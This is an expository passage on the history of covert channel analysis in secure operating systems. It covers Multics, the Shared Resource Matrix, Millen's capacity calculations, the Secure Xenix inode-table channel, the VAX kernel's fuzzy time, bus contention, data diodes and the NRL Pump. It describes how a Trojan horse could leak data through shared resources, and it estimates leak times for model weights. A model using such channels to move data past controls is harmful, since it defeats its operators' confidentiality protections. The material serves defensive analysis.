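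Honeywell added the military access rules to Multics at about the same time but made no changes to limit timing channels, according to Van Vleck. The evaluators did not object, since B2 required a search only for storage channels. In 1986, the National Computer Security Center described the channels in the scheduler and the paging system as "extremely noisy and quite slow", because a Multics program has so little information about the physical machine. Mullen's demonstration is a reason to doubt this judgment, though neither Mullen nor the Center published a measured rate. Auditing could not settle the question either, because page faults are too common to look suspicious in a log.

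### The Shared Resource Matrix

A group of experts cannot easily show an evaluator that they have considered everything. Kemmerer proposed a more systematic search, the Shared Resource Matrix, in the 1983 paper that widened the definition of a covert channel. The National Computer Security Center described the method in its 1993 guide.

The analyst begins by listing the system calls, the requests that programs can make to the trusted computing base. Each call gets a row in a table, and each variable that the calls can affect or reveal gets a column. The analyst writes R where a call can view (read) the variable and M where a call can alter (modify) it. An invented system with eight calls might have this matrix:

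| System call | Free disk space | Status line | Message from Low to High | Program's own current folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create file | R, M | | | |
| Delete file | M | | | |
| Update status | R | M | | |
| Show status | (R) | R | | |
| Send message up | | | M | |
| Read message | | | R | |
| Change folder | | | | M |
| Show folder | | | | R |
| **Verdict** | Potential channel | Potential channel | Legal | Same program |

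The analyst next adds indirect views, such as the R in parentheses. "Show status" never reads the disk, but "update status" reads the free space and writes it into the status line, so a program that reads the status line can be used to find the free space. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear.

A column that contains both an R and an M may let one program signal another. The analyst then checks whether the policy forbids that flow. In the example, messages travel from Low to High, which the policy allows. Only the program itself can see its current folder, so the sender and receiver would be the same. Kemmerer's method also excludes a variable that gives the receiver no useful information, such as a flag that every call sets to the same value. Free disk space and the status line remain possible channels, because a High program can change them and a Low program can see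 them.

Finally, the analyst has to work out how two programs would use each remaining candidate. Some candidates fail at this stage. For example, the Secure Xenix call that starts a new process alters the table of open files by raising the count of processes using each file. But the call does not add an entry to the table, so a sender cannot use it to fill the table.

### False alarms and missing entries

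The usual tools for the formal analysis that A1 required went through a specification one statement at a time and recorded where information moved. If a statement copies *b* into *a*, *a* must have at least as high a classification as *b*. Conditional statements also move information. If a program sets *w* to one value when *v* is zero and to another otherwise, anyone who sees *w* learns something about *v*. The tools turned these rules into formulas and passed them to a theorem prover. Any formula the prover could not prove indicated a possible leak.

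Most of these alarms were false. The National Computer Security Center's guide cites a Secure Xenix call that opens a message queue. A tool reports an illegal flow because one program can change a field in the queue's record and another can receive a result that depends on it. But the code checks both programs' permissions first, so the flow happens only when the policy allows it. The tool missed this because it analyzed the statements without the conditions under which they run. It also needed a fixed classification for every variable, but an internal variable's classification depends on which program is using it at the time.

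False alarms could greatly outnumber real channels. On SCOMP, a small secure computer that Honeywell designed as a communications processor for Multics, a flow tool left 68 formulas unproved, of which 14 led to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, only one of which was real. Someone had to check each alarm by hand. Kemmerer's matrix avoids many of these alarms because it does not assign classifications to internal variables, but for the same reason it can list candidates that a flow tool would rule out automatically.

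Missed channels are a more serious problem than false alarms, and a matrix can miss channels if it is based on an incomplete description of the system. For three Secure Xenix variables, the guide compares a matrix built from the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant calls for one variable and a third for another.

Formal specifications also leave out some of a system's code. A significant amount of SCOMP's code, including code for auditing, debugging and measuring performance, had no counterpart in its specification. The designers considered this code irrelevant to security, but its variables could still carry signals. Analyzing the source code can in principle find every storage channel except those in the hardware. Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

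Nothing comparable existed for timing channels. The specification languages did not describe how long an operation takes, so the tools could not detect differences in timing. According to the guide, Kemmerer's matrix was no better at finding timing channels than checking the system calls one by one. Lampson's doubt about complete lists of channels was therefore still justified twenty years later, even for systems specialists had spent years analyzing.

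The search for ordinary security flaws in Multics is further evidence against trusting an expert's sense that a list is complete. Olin Sibert, one of the evaluators, recalled in Van Vleck's history that in 1984 he was "highly confident" the team would find nothing serious. The team then found five flaws, each of which let a logged-in user take over the system. An attacker who knew one of them would not have needed a covert channel. All five were coding mistakes that Honeywell could easily fix.

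### Millen's capacity method

A flow tool can show that a channel exists, but not how fast it is. Millen's 1987 paper *Covert Channel Capacity* proposed measuring a covert channel by its Shannon capacity. Two years later, Millen published a method for calculating the capacity of noiseless channels, and the National Computer Security Center's guide recommends this method for A1 systems.

The method counts messages. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different messages that take exactly time *t* to send. Choosing one of *N*(*t*) messages conveys log₂ *N*(*t*) bits, so over a long time the rate approaches

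C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t grows without limit.

If a channel has two symbols and each takes one second to send, there are 2ᵗ possible messages of *t* seconds, so the capacity is one bit per second.

The method becomes useful when symbols take different times to send. Suppose a 0 takes one second and a 1 takes two. A message lasting *t* seconds is either a 0 followed by a message of *t* − 1 seconds, or a 1 followed by a message of *t* − 2 seconds. The number of possible messages is therefore N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2), which is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. Each Fibonacci number is eventually about 1.618 times the one before, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or 0.69 bits per second. A sender who used 0s and 1s equally often would average 1.5 seconds per bit, or 0.67 bits per second. The best code is slightly faster because it uses 0s more often.

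In most covert channels, the time also depends on the last symbol sent. A sender who has just filled a table can leave it full at no cost, but has to do some work to make room in it. Millen represents such a channel as two states, A and B, with four possible moves:

| Move | Time |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | a |
| A to B | b |
| B to A | c |
| Stay in B | d |

Let A(t) be the number of messages of length *t* that start in state A, and B(t) the number that start in state B. Splitting the messages by their first move gives

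A(t) = A(t − a) + B(t − b)

B(t) = A(t − c) + B(t − d).

Over long times, both numbers grow by the same factor *x* per unit of time, so A(t) = k·x^t and B(t) = m·x^t for some constants *k* and *m*, where x^t means *x* to the power *t*. Substituting these and dividing by x^t gives

k(1 − x^−a) = m·x^−b

m(1 − x^−d) = k·x^−c.

Multiplying the two equations together removes *k* and *m*:

(1 − x^−a)(1 − x^−d) = x^−(b + c).

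The capacity is log₂ *x*, for the largest *x* that solves this equation.

### The inode table in Secure Xenix

Unix systems describe each file in a record called an inode, and Secure Xenix kept the inodes of files in use in a table of limited size. When the table was full, an attempt to open another file failed. A High program could therefore signal by filling the table or leaving room in it, and a Low program could read the signal by trying to open a file.

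A full table represents 1, and a table with free space represents 0. The National Computer Security Center's guide calculates the rate from measurements on an IBM PS/2 Model 80. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds and closing one took 0.2 milliseconds. Passing control from one program to the other took 3 milliseconds and happened twice per signal, adding 6 milliseconds each time.

| Table before | Bit sent | Work done | Time in milliseconds |
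|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | The receiver fails to open a file | 12 + 6 = 18 |
| Full | 0 | The sender closes a file; the receiver opens one and closes it | 0.2 + 12 + 0.2 + 6 = 18.4 |
| Not full | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it | 12 + 0.2 + 6 = 18.2 |
| Not full | 1 | The sender opens a file; the receiver fails to open one | 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 |

With "full" as state A, the equation becomes

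(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4.

Its solution is *x* ≈ 1.0336. The capacity is log₂ 1.0336, or about 0.0476 bits per millisecond, which is 47.6 bits per second.

Tsai and Gligor published a simpler formula in 1988, which assumes that the four moves are equally common and averages their times. The average here is 21.15 milliseconds, which gives 47.3 bits per second. Millen's figure is higher because the best code uses the 30-millisecond move for about 22.5% of the signals instead of 25%. The two methods differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix channels where a 0 and a 1 took similar times. The guide still prefers Millen's, partly because analysts have to write down a realistic sequence of steps before using it, which exposes disagreements about what the channel involves.

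The figure of 47.6 is slightly too low to be an upper bound. The calculation uses 12 milliseconds for both successful and failed attempts to open a file, although the guide notes elsewhere that a failed attempt is always quicker. Shorter failures would make the channel somewhat faster.

At this rate, a 64-bit session key would leak in under a second and a half, and a terabyte of model weights would take about 5,300 years. If every operation ran a thousand times faster, the terabyte would take about five years. The Multics estimates assumed the fastest processors Honeywell offered.

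### Worst-case assumptions

Both methods assume that only the sender and receiver are running, that nothing garbles the signal, and that synchronizing the two programs takes no time. None of these assumptions is realistic on a busy time-sharing system. According to the National Computer Security Center, other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but a sender may be able to wait until few other programs are running. An analyst also cannot know how long synchronization takes, because the sender and receiver agree on the method privately.

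Millen used an invented machine to show how much other users can affect a channel's capacity. The machine has two positions, like a light switch. Three users can flip it, and one of them, the receiver, can see its position. If the receiver knows what the third user is doing, each look can reveal one bit about the sender's actions, so the capacity is one bit per look. If the third user is equally likely to have made an odd or an even number of flips, the position reveals nothing and the capacity is zero. A designer who relies on other users to hide the sender's actions runs the risk that an attacker might know what those users are doing or even control them.

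The measurements have to follow the same principle. In a typical Unix system, between ten and forty different calls could alter or view a given variable, and the analyst has to use the fastest one that the channel can use. Enlarging a file in Secure Xenix was quicker than shrinking it, for example, but only shrinking it freed disk space. A rate based on the wrong operation could lead designers to slow the system unnecessarily. The time for switching between programs also varies from one measurement to the next, so the guide suggests measuring it perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the minimum.

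Bandwidth is also a poor measure of channels that transfer a fixed amount of data and then disappear, because they have no lasting rate. The guide advises analysts to still consider these channels if the amount is large.

### Channels used together

A sender can use more than one channel. Two programs can set several variables before passing control, so that many bits need only one switch between programs. Alternatively, several pairs of programs can use different channels at the same time on separate processors. The National Computer Security Center suggests estimating the effect by setting the switching time to zero in both cases and, for parallel channels, adding their rates. With no switching time, the rate of the inode channel alone rises from 47.6 to about 67 bits per second.

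Multics had a defense that covered such combinations, although the criteria did not require one. Each operation that could carry a signal, such as a mailbox growing by a page, added one to a counter for the process responsible. After every 100 such events, Multics checked how long they had taken. If they had taken less than a second, it delayed the process until its rate fell below 10 bits per second and wrote an audit message. Administrators could adjust these figures. Ordinary programs rarely reached the threshold, so the defense hardly slowed the system unless someone tried to use a channel.

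The evaluators at the National Computer Security Center concluded that no process could leak more than 100 bits per second through any combination of these channels. This assumes that each event carries no more than one bit. The counter also belonged to a single process, so several processes working together could presumably exceed the limit, and it counted only the events that Honeywell's developers had recognized as possible signals. Still, the counter capped the total across channels, which the Orange Book's separate limits did not.

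### Partitions, random numbers and delays

Giving each level its own part of a resource removes a channel completely, as with the disk pack, but the effect on performance depends on the resource. If a system divides its memory permanently between levels, one level may run short while another has memory to spare. Dividing up names has little effect on performance. Unix programs communicate through named objects, and a system can give each level a separate set of names.

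Some channels depend on counting events. Most Unix systems of the time numbered new processes in order. A Low program could start two processes and check whether their numbers were consecutive. If they weren't, another program had started a process in between, which could stand for a 1. The National Computer Security Center put the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Choosing unused numbers at random makes the rate negligible with almost no overhead, as long as there are enough numbers to choose from.

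Loepere also suggested making the system's answers less precise, so that each carries fewer bits. For example, if a program requests the color of a falling leaf, the system can return "orange" rather than "burnt amber" or "rust". This works only where legitimate programs do not need the detail.

For resource-exhaustion channels, the usual remedy was to delay the error message. This rarely slows ordinary programs, which seldom find a table full, but it repeatedly slows a program using the channel. Choosing where to put the delay is harder, because many system calls can reach the same table by different routes. A delay deep in the code, where the routes meet, covers them all, but it has to be long enough for the fastest call and so slows the others more than necessary.

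The delay needed also depends on how capacity is measured. If the designers of Secure Xenix had wanted to slow the inode channel to 1 bit per second by delaying every failed attempt to open a file, the averaging formula would have given a delay of just under two seconds. But only the 1s incur the delay, so a sender can limit its effect by using fewer 1s. By Millen's method, the channel would still carry about 2.5 bits per second with that delay, and reducing it to 1 would require a delay of about 6.3 seconds.

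None of these remedies works for shared hardware. Two processors that use the same path to memory slow each other down, and the operating system cannot give each security level its own path. Instead, it can let programs run simultaneously only if they are at the same level. The guide describes this as a mode that administrators could turn on when needed. In this mode, if all the waiting programs are at different levels, only one processor can be used at a time.

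## The VAX security kernel and its deliberately inaccurate clocks

In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation tried another remedy for covert channels in the shared hardware of its VAX computers. Programs at different security levels could run at once, but none had an accurate clock with which to detect the others.

### A virtual VAX for each security level

Paul Karger and Steven Lipner thought of the VAX security kernel after a security conference in 1981. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes the kernel as a hypervisor that divided one VAX into several virtual machines. Each ran a full copy of VMS, Digital's main operating system, or ULTRIX-32, Digital's version of Unix. The kernel had to meet all the A1 requirements and still run existing software at an acceptable speed.

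Digital had first considered a small secure kernel with a layer of software on top that imitated VMS. That layer would have cost about as much to write as VMS itself, and programmers would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. A processor's interface is simpler and rarely changes, so Digital imitated the hardware instead.

The kernel gave each virtual machine a classification and applied the military access rules to whole virtual machines and virtual disks, not to the programs and files inside them. An intruder who took over the operating system in one virtual machine could at worst affect other virtual machines that shared disks with it.

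Programs in a virtual machine run directly on the processor most of the time. When a program tries an instruction that reveals or changes the machine's privileged state, the hardware must interrupt it and pass control to the kernel, which simulates the instruction's effect as it would be on a separate VAX. Several VAX instructions revealed this state without an interruption, so Digital changed the microcode, the processor's low-level program for carrying out each instruction. VMS also used all four of the VAX's privilege levels, which left none for the kernel. Digital merged the top two levels of each virtual machine and reserved the real top level for the kernel. The virtual machines lost little protection, because VMS already let any program at the second level move to the first.

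The kernel also restricted a legitimate channel, the lowering of a file's classification by authorized users. They inspected the file on paper or on screen first, but a Trojan horse might have hidden data in characters they could not see. The kernel therefore rejected any file that contained anything other than printing characters, spaces and page breaks, or that had a line ending with a space. A Trojan horse could presumably still encode data in the choice of words without giving a reader reason for suspicion.

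### Reviews, tests and a formal specification

Colleagues reviewed the design and code of every change, however small. Developers ran a standard set of tests at least once a week, and every two weeks they ran a separate 30-hour test of the user commands. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers worked in virtual machines running on the kernel they were building. The computer stood in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to Digital's internal network.

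For the A1 rating, the team was writing a formal specification, which it estimated would take about 12,400 lines for a kernel of roughly 50,000 executable statements. Writing it had already exposed several bugs. To search for covert channels, the team automated Kemmerer's Shared Resource Matrix with tools that traced information through the code. Tracing the code avoided the kind of gap that the reference manuals had left in the analysis of Secure Xenix, but it could not find channels in the hardware. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of formal verification, lists the practical impossibility of eliminating covert channels as one of the reasons formal analysis of security was harder than it first appeared.

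By 1990, the National Computer Security Center's evaluation of the kernel had reached its Design Analysis Phase. The kernel ran at 30% to 90% of the capacity of ordinary VMS, depending on the workload.

### Two processors on one memory bus

The most troublesome channel was in the bus, the shared set of wires over which processors reach memory. A High program can load the bus or leave it alone, and a Low program on another processor can detect whether its own requests slow down. James Gray of the Naval Research Laboratory describes the principle in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (1993). One signal per millisecond gives 1,000 bits per second, ten times the rate that the Orange Book called high, and Wei-Ming Hu of Digital found that the channel could run even faster.

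Access rules cannot prevent the leak, because neither program reads the other's memory. The sender is likely to be a Trojan horse, because a disloyal user with a High clearance could more easily "pass notes in the park", as Gray puts it.

### Fuzzy time

The Low program needs a time reference to measure how quickly the bus serves its requests, so Hu's remedy was to deny it an accurate clock. Hu presented the method, called fuzzy time, at a conference in 1991, and Hu (1992), a later journal article, describes it as a collection of techniques for making all the clocks available to a process noisy. Unlike Lipner's virtual clock, which would have left out the delays that other programs caused, fuzzy time included them but made them hard to measure.

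Making the system clock inaccurate is not enough, because a program can use other events as a clock, such as timer interrupts, the completion of a disk request or the arrival of data from a device. The kernel intercepted these events and held them until the next tick of a random clock, then delivered them together. It also held outgoing requests until a tick. The interval between ticks was a random number of microseconds between 1,000 and 19,000, averaging 10 milliseconds. Programs received incoming events every 20 milliseconds on average, presumably because ticks for incoming and outgoing events alternated. The kernel kept the time of day to the millisecond but gave programs a version rounded to the nearest tenth of a second, which it updated only at a tick.

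This slows the bus channel in two ways. First, the receiver gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sender can try to compensate by using many levels of bus traffic instead of two, but the number of bits per signal grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. To get back to 1,000 bits per second, each signal would have to carry 20 bits, so the receiver would have to tell about a million levels apart. Second, each processor has its own random clock, so the sender cannot tell when the receiver's next tick will come or when to start or stop a signal.

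Digital's covert channel team wrote a sender and a receiver and tested them on the real system. With fuzzy time, the channel carried less than 10 bits per second, a reduction of at least a hundredfold. In benchmarks with several programs running, fuzzy time used 5% to 6% of processor time. Twenty years later, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham revived the idea for cloud computing in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (2011).

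### A measured rate and an upper bound

The team's figure is the rate at which one pair of programs sent data, which may be lower than the channel's capacity. Gray pointed out that a test program sending *n* bits per second proves only that the capacity is at least *n*. An attacker with a better code might send data faster, so a defender who wants to guarantee that a leak stays below some rate needs an upper bound that holds for every possible code.

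Millen's method can give such a bound for a noiseless channel like the inode table in Secure Xenix. Fuzzy time adds noise, and the effect of that noise depends on what has already happened. Gray wrote the capacity in bits per second as

C = lim (1000/t) · max I(X; Y), as t grows without limit.

Here *X* is what the sender does over *t* milliseconds and *Y* is what the receiver observes. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X*. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose its signals.

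Gray could not calculate this, even after assuming that in each millisecond the sender either loads the bus or leaves it alone. In a tenth of a second, the sender has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than 10³⁰, and the analyst has to find the best probability for each. The analyst also can't treat each millisecond separately, because the next reading depends on when the receiver's last tick came and how many requests have finished since. Gray did not find a formula that would avoid the search. Hu told Gray that Digital's team had also believed the problem was intractable.

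The channel's capacity depends on what an analyst assumes about the channel's environment. Later in 1993, Gray showed in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* how to calculate the capacity under the weakest of several such assumptions, and did so for realistic settings. The result is an upper bound on the capacity under the stronger assumptions, where direct calculation still seemed intractable.

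Jonathan Trostle of MITRE gave a more specific reason to doubt Digital's figure. Trostle (1993) analyzed a model of an operating system with fuzzy time and, using the VAX kernel's 20-millisecond average, predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit per tick. That is at least five times the rate in Digital's tests. Trostle's proposed countermeasures included a redesign of the scheduler, so the channel may have used shared processor time rather than the bus. If so, the two figures are compatible, but Digital's bus test did not measure how fast the whole system could leak.

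This uncertainty matters less for a very large secret. At 10 bits per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years to leak. If the true capacity were a hundred times higher, it would still take about 250 years.

### Costs that the benchmarks missed

Gray thought fuzzy time was "an excellent idea" but wanted to describe disadvantages that Hu had largely omitted. Most obviously, programs no longer know the exact time, which may make the system useless for real-time work.

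Fuzzy time also interferes with High programs reading Low data, which the military rules allow. If a High program can quickly read memory that a Low program is writing, the Low program can use that memory to signal each of its ticks. The High program can then time its sending to those ticks, which removes much of the protection. Digital's designers planned to delay these reads too, but they had not yet built shared memory between virtual machines when the project ended. Gray noted that some new methods for multilevel databases depended on fast reads of this kind.

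This was a serious restriction, because sharing data is a major reason to use a multilevel machine. Karger (2005), in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*, argues that users who only want isolation can usually buy separate computers. He names Digital's kernel as one of the two best examples of a secure hypervisor that lets virtual machines share resources, and calls a shared file store the most critical feature of such a system. Virtual machines on the VAX kernel could share disks, but fuzzy time delayed every disk request.

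Digital's figure of 5% to 6% measures throughput, not response time. A disk request waits for one tick, and the reply waits for another. If ticks of each kind come 20 milliseconds apart on average, and requests and replies arrive at random moments, the two waits add at least 20 milliseconds on average. The processor can run other programs in the meantime, so the delay would barely affect the benchmarks. A database that makes many requests one after another would slow down much more, but Gray found no analysis of response time in Digital's papers.

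The random clock also needed more than 1,400 random bits per second, because the kernel chose one of 18,001 possible intervals about a hundred times a second, and each choice took just over 14 bits. Good random number generators tend to be slow, so Digital's designers accepted a poorer one to get enough numbers. An attacker who could predict the intervals, or even work them out later, could undo much of the protection.

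### Probabilistic partitioning

Gray proposed randomizing access to the bus and leaving the clock accurate. All processors share a regular tick every 10 milliseconds, and the system holds events until that tick so that programs have no faster clock. At each tick, a generator sends one random bit to the hardware that connects the processors to the bus. If the bit is 1, the processors compete for the bus as usual until the next tick. If it is 0, each processor can use the bus only during its own fixed time slices, even when the others are idle. The High program then has no effect on the Low program's speed, so nothing leaks during that interval.

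An administrator would set *r*, the probability of ordinary competition. Each interval is independent of the last, so an analyst can calculate the capacity. Gray assumed that the sender could produce 100 distinguishable levels of bus traffic, and that a partitioned bus looks to the receiver like a fully loaded one. A sender can therefore avoid the full load and use the other 99 levels. Whenever the receiver sees a full load, it knows that partitioning has blocked the signal. A fraction *r* of the signals gets through, and with 100 ticks a second the capacity is

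C ≈ 100 · r · log₂ 99 ≈ 663r bits per second.

Gray calculated the capacity numerically and also got an almost straight line, which curves slightly near *r* = 1.

The largest amount of bus traffic available to a single processor follows a straight line too:

T(r) = (1 − r)T₁ + rT₂,

where T₁ is the most it can get when the bus is partitioned and T₂ the most it can get under ordinary competition. The table shows both results for a machine with four processors, on the assumption that one processor can use the whole bus when the others are idle.

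| Probability of ordinary competition, *r* | Capacity of the bus channel | Most of the bus one processor can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 664 bits/s | 100% |
| 0.5 | 331 bits/s | 63% |
| 0.15 | 99 bits/s | 36% |
| 0.015 | 10 bits/s | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% |

Even without partitioning, the 10-millisecond clock keeps the channel below the 1,000 bits per second that Hu found. But to guarantee a limit of 10 bits per second, the hardware has to partition the bus 98.5% of the time. Permanent partitioning takes only one more percentage point of the bus from a processor and closes the channel completely. The machine as a whole does not lose capacity if every processor is busy, but Gray acknowledged that the loss to a single processor could be serious enough to require a faster bus.

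The guarantee also depends on the assumed 100 levels of traffic, which designers would have to check by testing. But capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels, so a wrong guess has a limited effect. In Gray's illustration, the receiver completes between 5,000 and 10,000 requests per interval, so it can count at most 5,001 different values. With that many levels, the capacity would be about 1,230*r*, less than twice the capacity with 100 levels.

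Probabilistic partitioning needs only 100 random bits per second and doesn't limit how fast High programs can read Low data. But it protects only the bus, while fuzzy time slows every channel that depends on a clock, including undiscovered ones. Probabilistic partitioning also needs special hardware, which Hu had deliberately avoided. Gray suggested that designers might combine the two methods, but had not built probabilistic partitioning or measured its effect on real programs.

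### The disk-arm channel

Some channels depend on the order of events more than on their exact timing. In Schaefer's disk-arm channel, a High program's requests move the arm that carries a disk's reading heads, and the arm's position can then affect which of two Low requests the disk serves first. The Low program can learn something from the order of the replies without timing them. A random delay does not hide this information if the replies still arrive in the same order.

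The channel is also hard to classify. The arm's position is a stored state, which suggests a storage channel, but it makes one request finish sooner than another. Millen recalls that John Wray, also of Digital, called it a timing channel with a storage exploitation, but wonders whether it was the other way around.

### The cancellation in 1990

Digital canceled the evaluation in 1990, before the kernel received a rating. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) summarizes the reason as "an insufficient market" and cites *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012), which includes the reasons for the cancellation among the project's lessons.

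The wider record supports this explanation. By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems to have completed an evaluation at B2 or above, and IBM had given Secure Xenix away to a security consulting company rather than keep selling it. Commercial customers turned out not to want classification labels. The National Computer Security Center had moved on to a campaign called "C2 by '92", which promoted a class with no covert channel requirements. Lipner counts 32 evaluations at C2 between 1984 and 1998, and only 4 at A1. Digital had expected a limited market from the start, which was one reason it rejected the more expensive design that imitated VMS.

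Defending against covert channels made the kernel harder to develop and slower to run. The A1 rating required a formal search for them, and fuzzy time used 5% to 6% of the processor and lengthened response times by an unknown amount. But Karger and colleagues had measured 10% to 70% less capacity for the kernel than for ordinary VMS, so fuzzy time was probably a small part of the speed a customer would have given up. A less burdensome defense against covert channels would not have created more demand for A1 systems.

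## The NRL Pump and the use of separate machines

Organizations could also keep classification levels apart by giving each level its own computer. Programs on separate computers share no processor, memory bus or disk, so they cannot use most of the channels found in Multics, Secure Xenix and the VAX kernel. But people working at High usually need data from Low, and a link that carries data upward can also carry a signal back to Low.

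### The case against slow leaks

Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann of SRI International wanted multilevel systems with no covert channels at all. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they rejected the Orange Book's tolerance of slow channels, because slowing a channel only makes a spy wait longer. In one of their examples, a channel so noisy that it leaks a millionth of a bit per second still gives a spy the answer to a yes-or-no question in almost twelve days. In another, a digit arrives about every 17 minutes and is wrong a quarter of the time, but if the sender keeps repeating the answer, the spy can be 99% sure of it after about five hours.

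This argument is strongest for secrets only a few bits long. At a millionth of a bit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 billion years to leak. Proctor and Neumann would also tolerate a slow channel if the data would lose its classification before it could get out, or if the data had a price and a Trojan horse would cost more than the data was worth. They thought pricing national security secrets was "foolish and perhaps illegal". A company can price its model weights more easily, so it has a better case for accepting a slow leak than the installations they had in mind.

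### Single-level processors and multilevel disks

Proctor and Neumann suspected that most covert channels came from dividing resources among security levels according to demand. Fixed shares would close these channels but leave a processor idle whenever a level did not use its share.

They described two compromises. In delayed allocation, High can borrow processor time that Low is not using, and Low can reclaim it after a delay that is the same whether or not High has borrowed it. In manual allocation, the shares change only in response to something a Trojan horse cannot fake, such as the number of people logged in at each level.

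A shared processor would be free of covert channels only if it applied fixed shares or one of these compromises to its time, its memory, the memory bus and every service of the operating system kernel. Proctor and Neumann doubted that a practical general-purpose machine could do this. Fixed shares for everything might be possible, but one shared processor would then be hardly more efficient than several separate ones, and processors were getting cheaper. They therefore recommended that each processor handle only one security level, and that only simpler devices, mainly disk drives and network interface units, handle several levels.

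Proctor and Neumann's design for a multilevel disk drive gives each level its own scheduled periods of access, and only an operator can change the schedule. Once a lower level has finished, a higher level may use the rest of the lower level's period, but the drive must return its arm to a set position before the period ends. High requests therefore cannot affect where Low finds the arm, which closes Schaefer's disk-arm channel. High computers would read copies of Low files from these disks, and ordinary work would use single-level disks. Nobody had tried to build such a drive, so they were not certain it could be free of covert channels.

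The design has drawbacks. High copies lag behind the Low originals, a Low program cannot get automatic confirmation that its data has reached High, and lowering a file's classification is partly manual. An installation also needs at least one processor per level, which is impractical when there are hundreds of combinations of classification and project. For such cases, Proctor and Neumann suggested grouping levels that exactly the same people are allowed to see. Covert channels within a group do no harm, because everyone who could receive a leak may read the data anyway.

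Military computing did move toward separate machines, but with the trusted part in the link between them instead of in the disk. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, reported that developers had built only a handful of high-assurance multilevel computers in 20 years, and that organizations rarely used them in operations because they were expensive, hard to use and behind commercial products by the time they passed evaluation. They recommended commercial computers for general work and small trusted devices to separate the levels. Boeing still advertises such a device in *Cyber Solutions*, saying that it transfers data between disconnected classified networks and has been in use for over 20 years.

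### Acknowledgements and data diodes

The military rules allow a Low computer to send data to a High one. But messages get lost and receivers run out of space, so a sender normally waits for an acknowledgement, a short reply confirming receipt, and resends the message if none arrives. Even if every acknowledgement is identical, a Trojan horse at High can vary the delay before each one, and a Low program can measure that delay.

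Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) calculated the capacity of this channel in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993). High sends a 0 by replying after the shortest possible time, *d*, and a 1 by replying after 2*d*. The capacity is 0.69/*d*, by the same Fibonacci calculation as for a channel with one-second and two-second symbols. If High also uses delays of 3*d*, 4*d* and so on, the capacity approaches 1/*d*. Because *d* cannot be shorter than the fixed overhead, *O*, of exchanging a message and its acknowledgement, the capacity is at most 1/*O*, or 100 bits per second for an overhead of 10 milliseconds.

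An ordinary buffer between the two computers does not solve the problem. While the buffer has room, it can acknowledge Low's messages at once, whatever High does. But High can stop taking messages until the buffer is full. Each new message from Low then has to wait until High removes one, so High again controls the timing of the acknowledgments.

A data diode closes the channel by sending no acknowledgements. It is a one-way link, typically an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software at High can send anything back through it. The device is simple enough for evaluators to examine very thoroughly. According to Route Fifty's *Tenix Datagate, EAL 7*, a commercial data diode achieved EAL7, the highest Common Criteria level.

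The disadvantage is that Low gets no confirmation that its data arrived. According to the manual for Cogent DataHub, a program for transferring industrial data, no one can guarantee zero data loss through a diode. If the receiver fails, the sender keeps sending, and any data sent before the connection is restored is lost. Sending everything several times makes a loss less likely but still gives no confirmation.

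Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, illustrate the problem with a payroll system. A Low program asks a High program to calculate an employee's pay, then resets the employee's recorded hours to zero. If the request gets lost and Low receives no reply, Low may erase the hours before High has read them.

Diodes can also point outward. Owl's *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal*, a manufacturer's white paper, describes industrial plants that use them to send out operating data for remote monitoring while keeping malware out. A diode in this direction protects the plant from outside commands but does not keep the plant's data secret.

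### How the Pump works

Kang and Moskowitz wanted to keep acknowledgements but make their timing a poor signal. Their device, the NRL Pump, sits between the two computers and works as follows:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump and waits for an acknowledgement.
2. The Pump puts the message in its buffer. If the buffer is full, the message has to wait until High takes another one.
3. The Pump waits for a further, random time and then sends Low the acknowledgement.
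4. Meanwhile, the Pump delivers the stored messages to High in order. It removes each one when High acknowledges it.
5. The Pump averages High's last *m* response times and uses this moving average to set the average length of the random delay in step 3.

The aim is for Low to wait, on average, as long as High takes to respond. Let *H* be the moving average of High's response times, *q* the probability that the buffer is full, and *s* the average extra wait when it is. The average random delay is then

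A = H − O − q·s.

For example, suppose High has recently taken 50 milliseconds per message, the overhead is 10 milliseconds, and the buffer is full 5% of the time, with an average extra wait of 40 milliseconds when it is full. The random delay then averages 50 − 10 − (0.05 × 40) = 38 milliseconds.

Matching the two speeds keeps the buffer from filling up without leaving High short of messages. Low cannot send faster than High receives for long anyway, so Kang and Moskowitz expected almost no loss of performance when no Trojan horse was present. But *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) notes that the Pump imposes a time penalty on honest users. These claims can both be right, because the Pump need not reduce long-run throughput, but a Low program with a short burst of messages has to wait for delayed acknowledgements even when the buffer has plenty of room. Bursts also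 make it harder to choose the buffer's size. In *The Modulated-Input Modulated-Output Model*, Moskowitz and Kang simulated bursts from the sender and busy periods at the receiver, and found that a standard queueing model underestimated the space needed.

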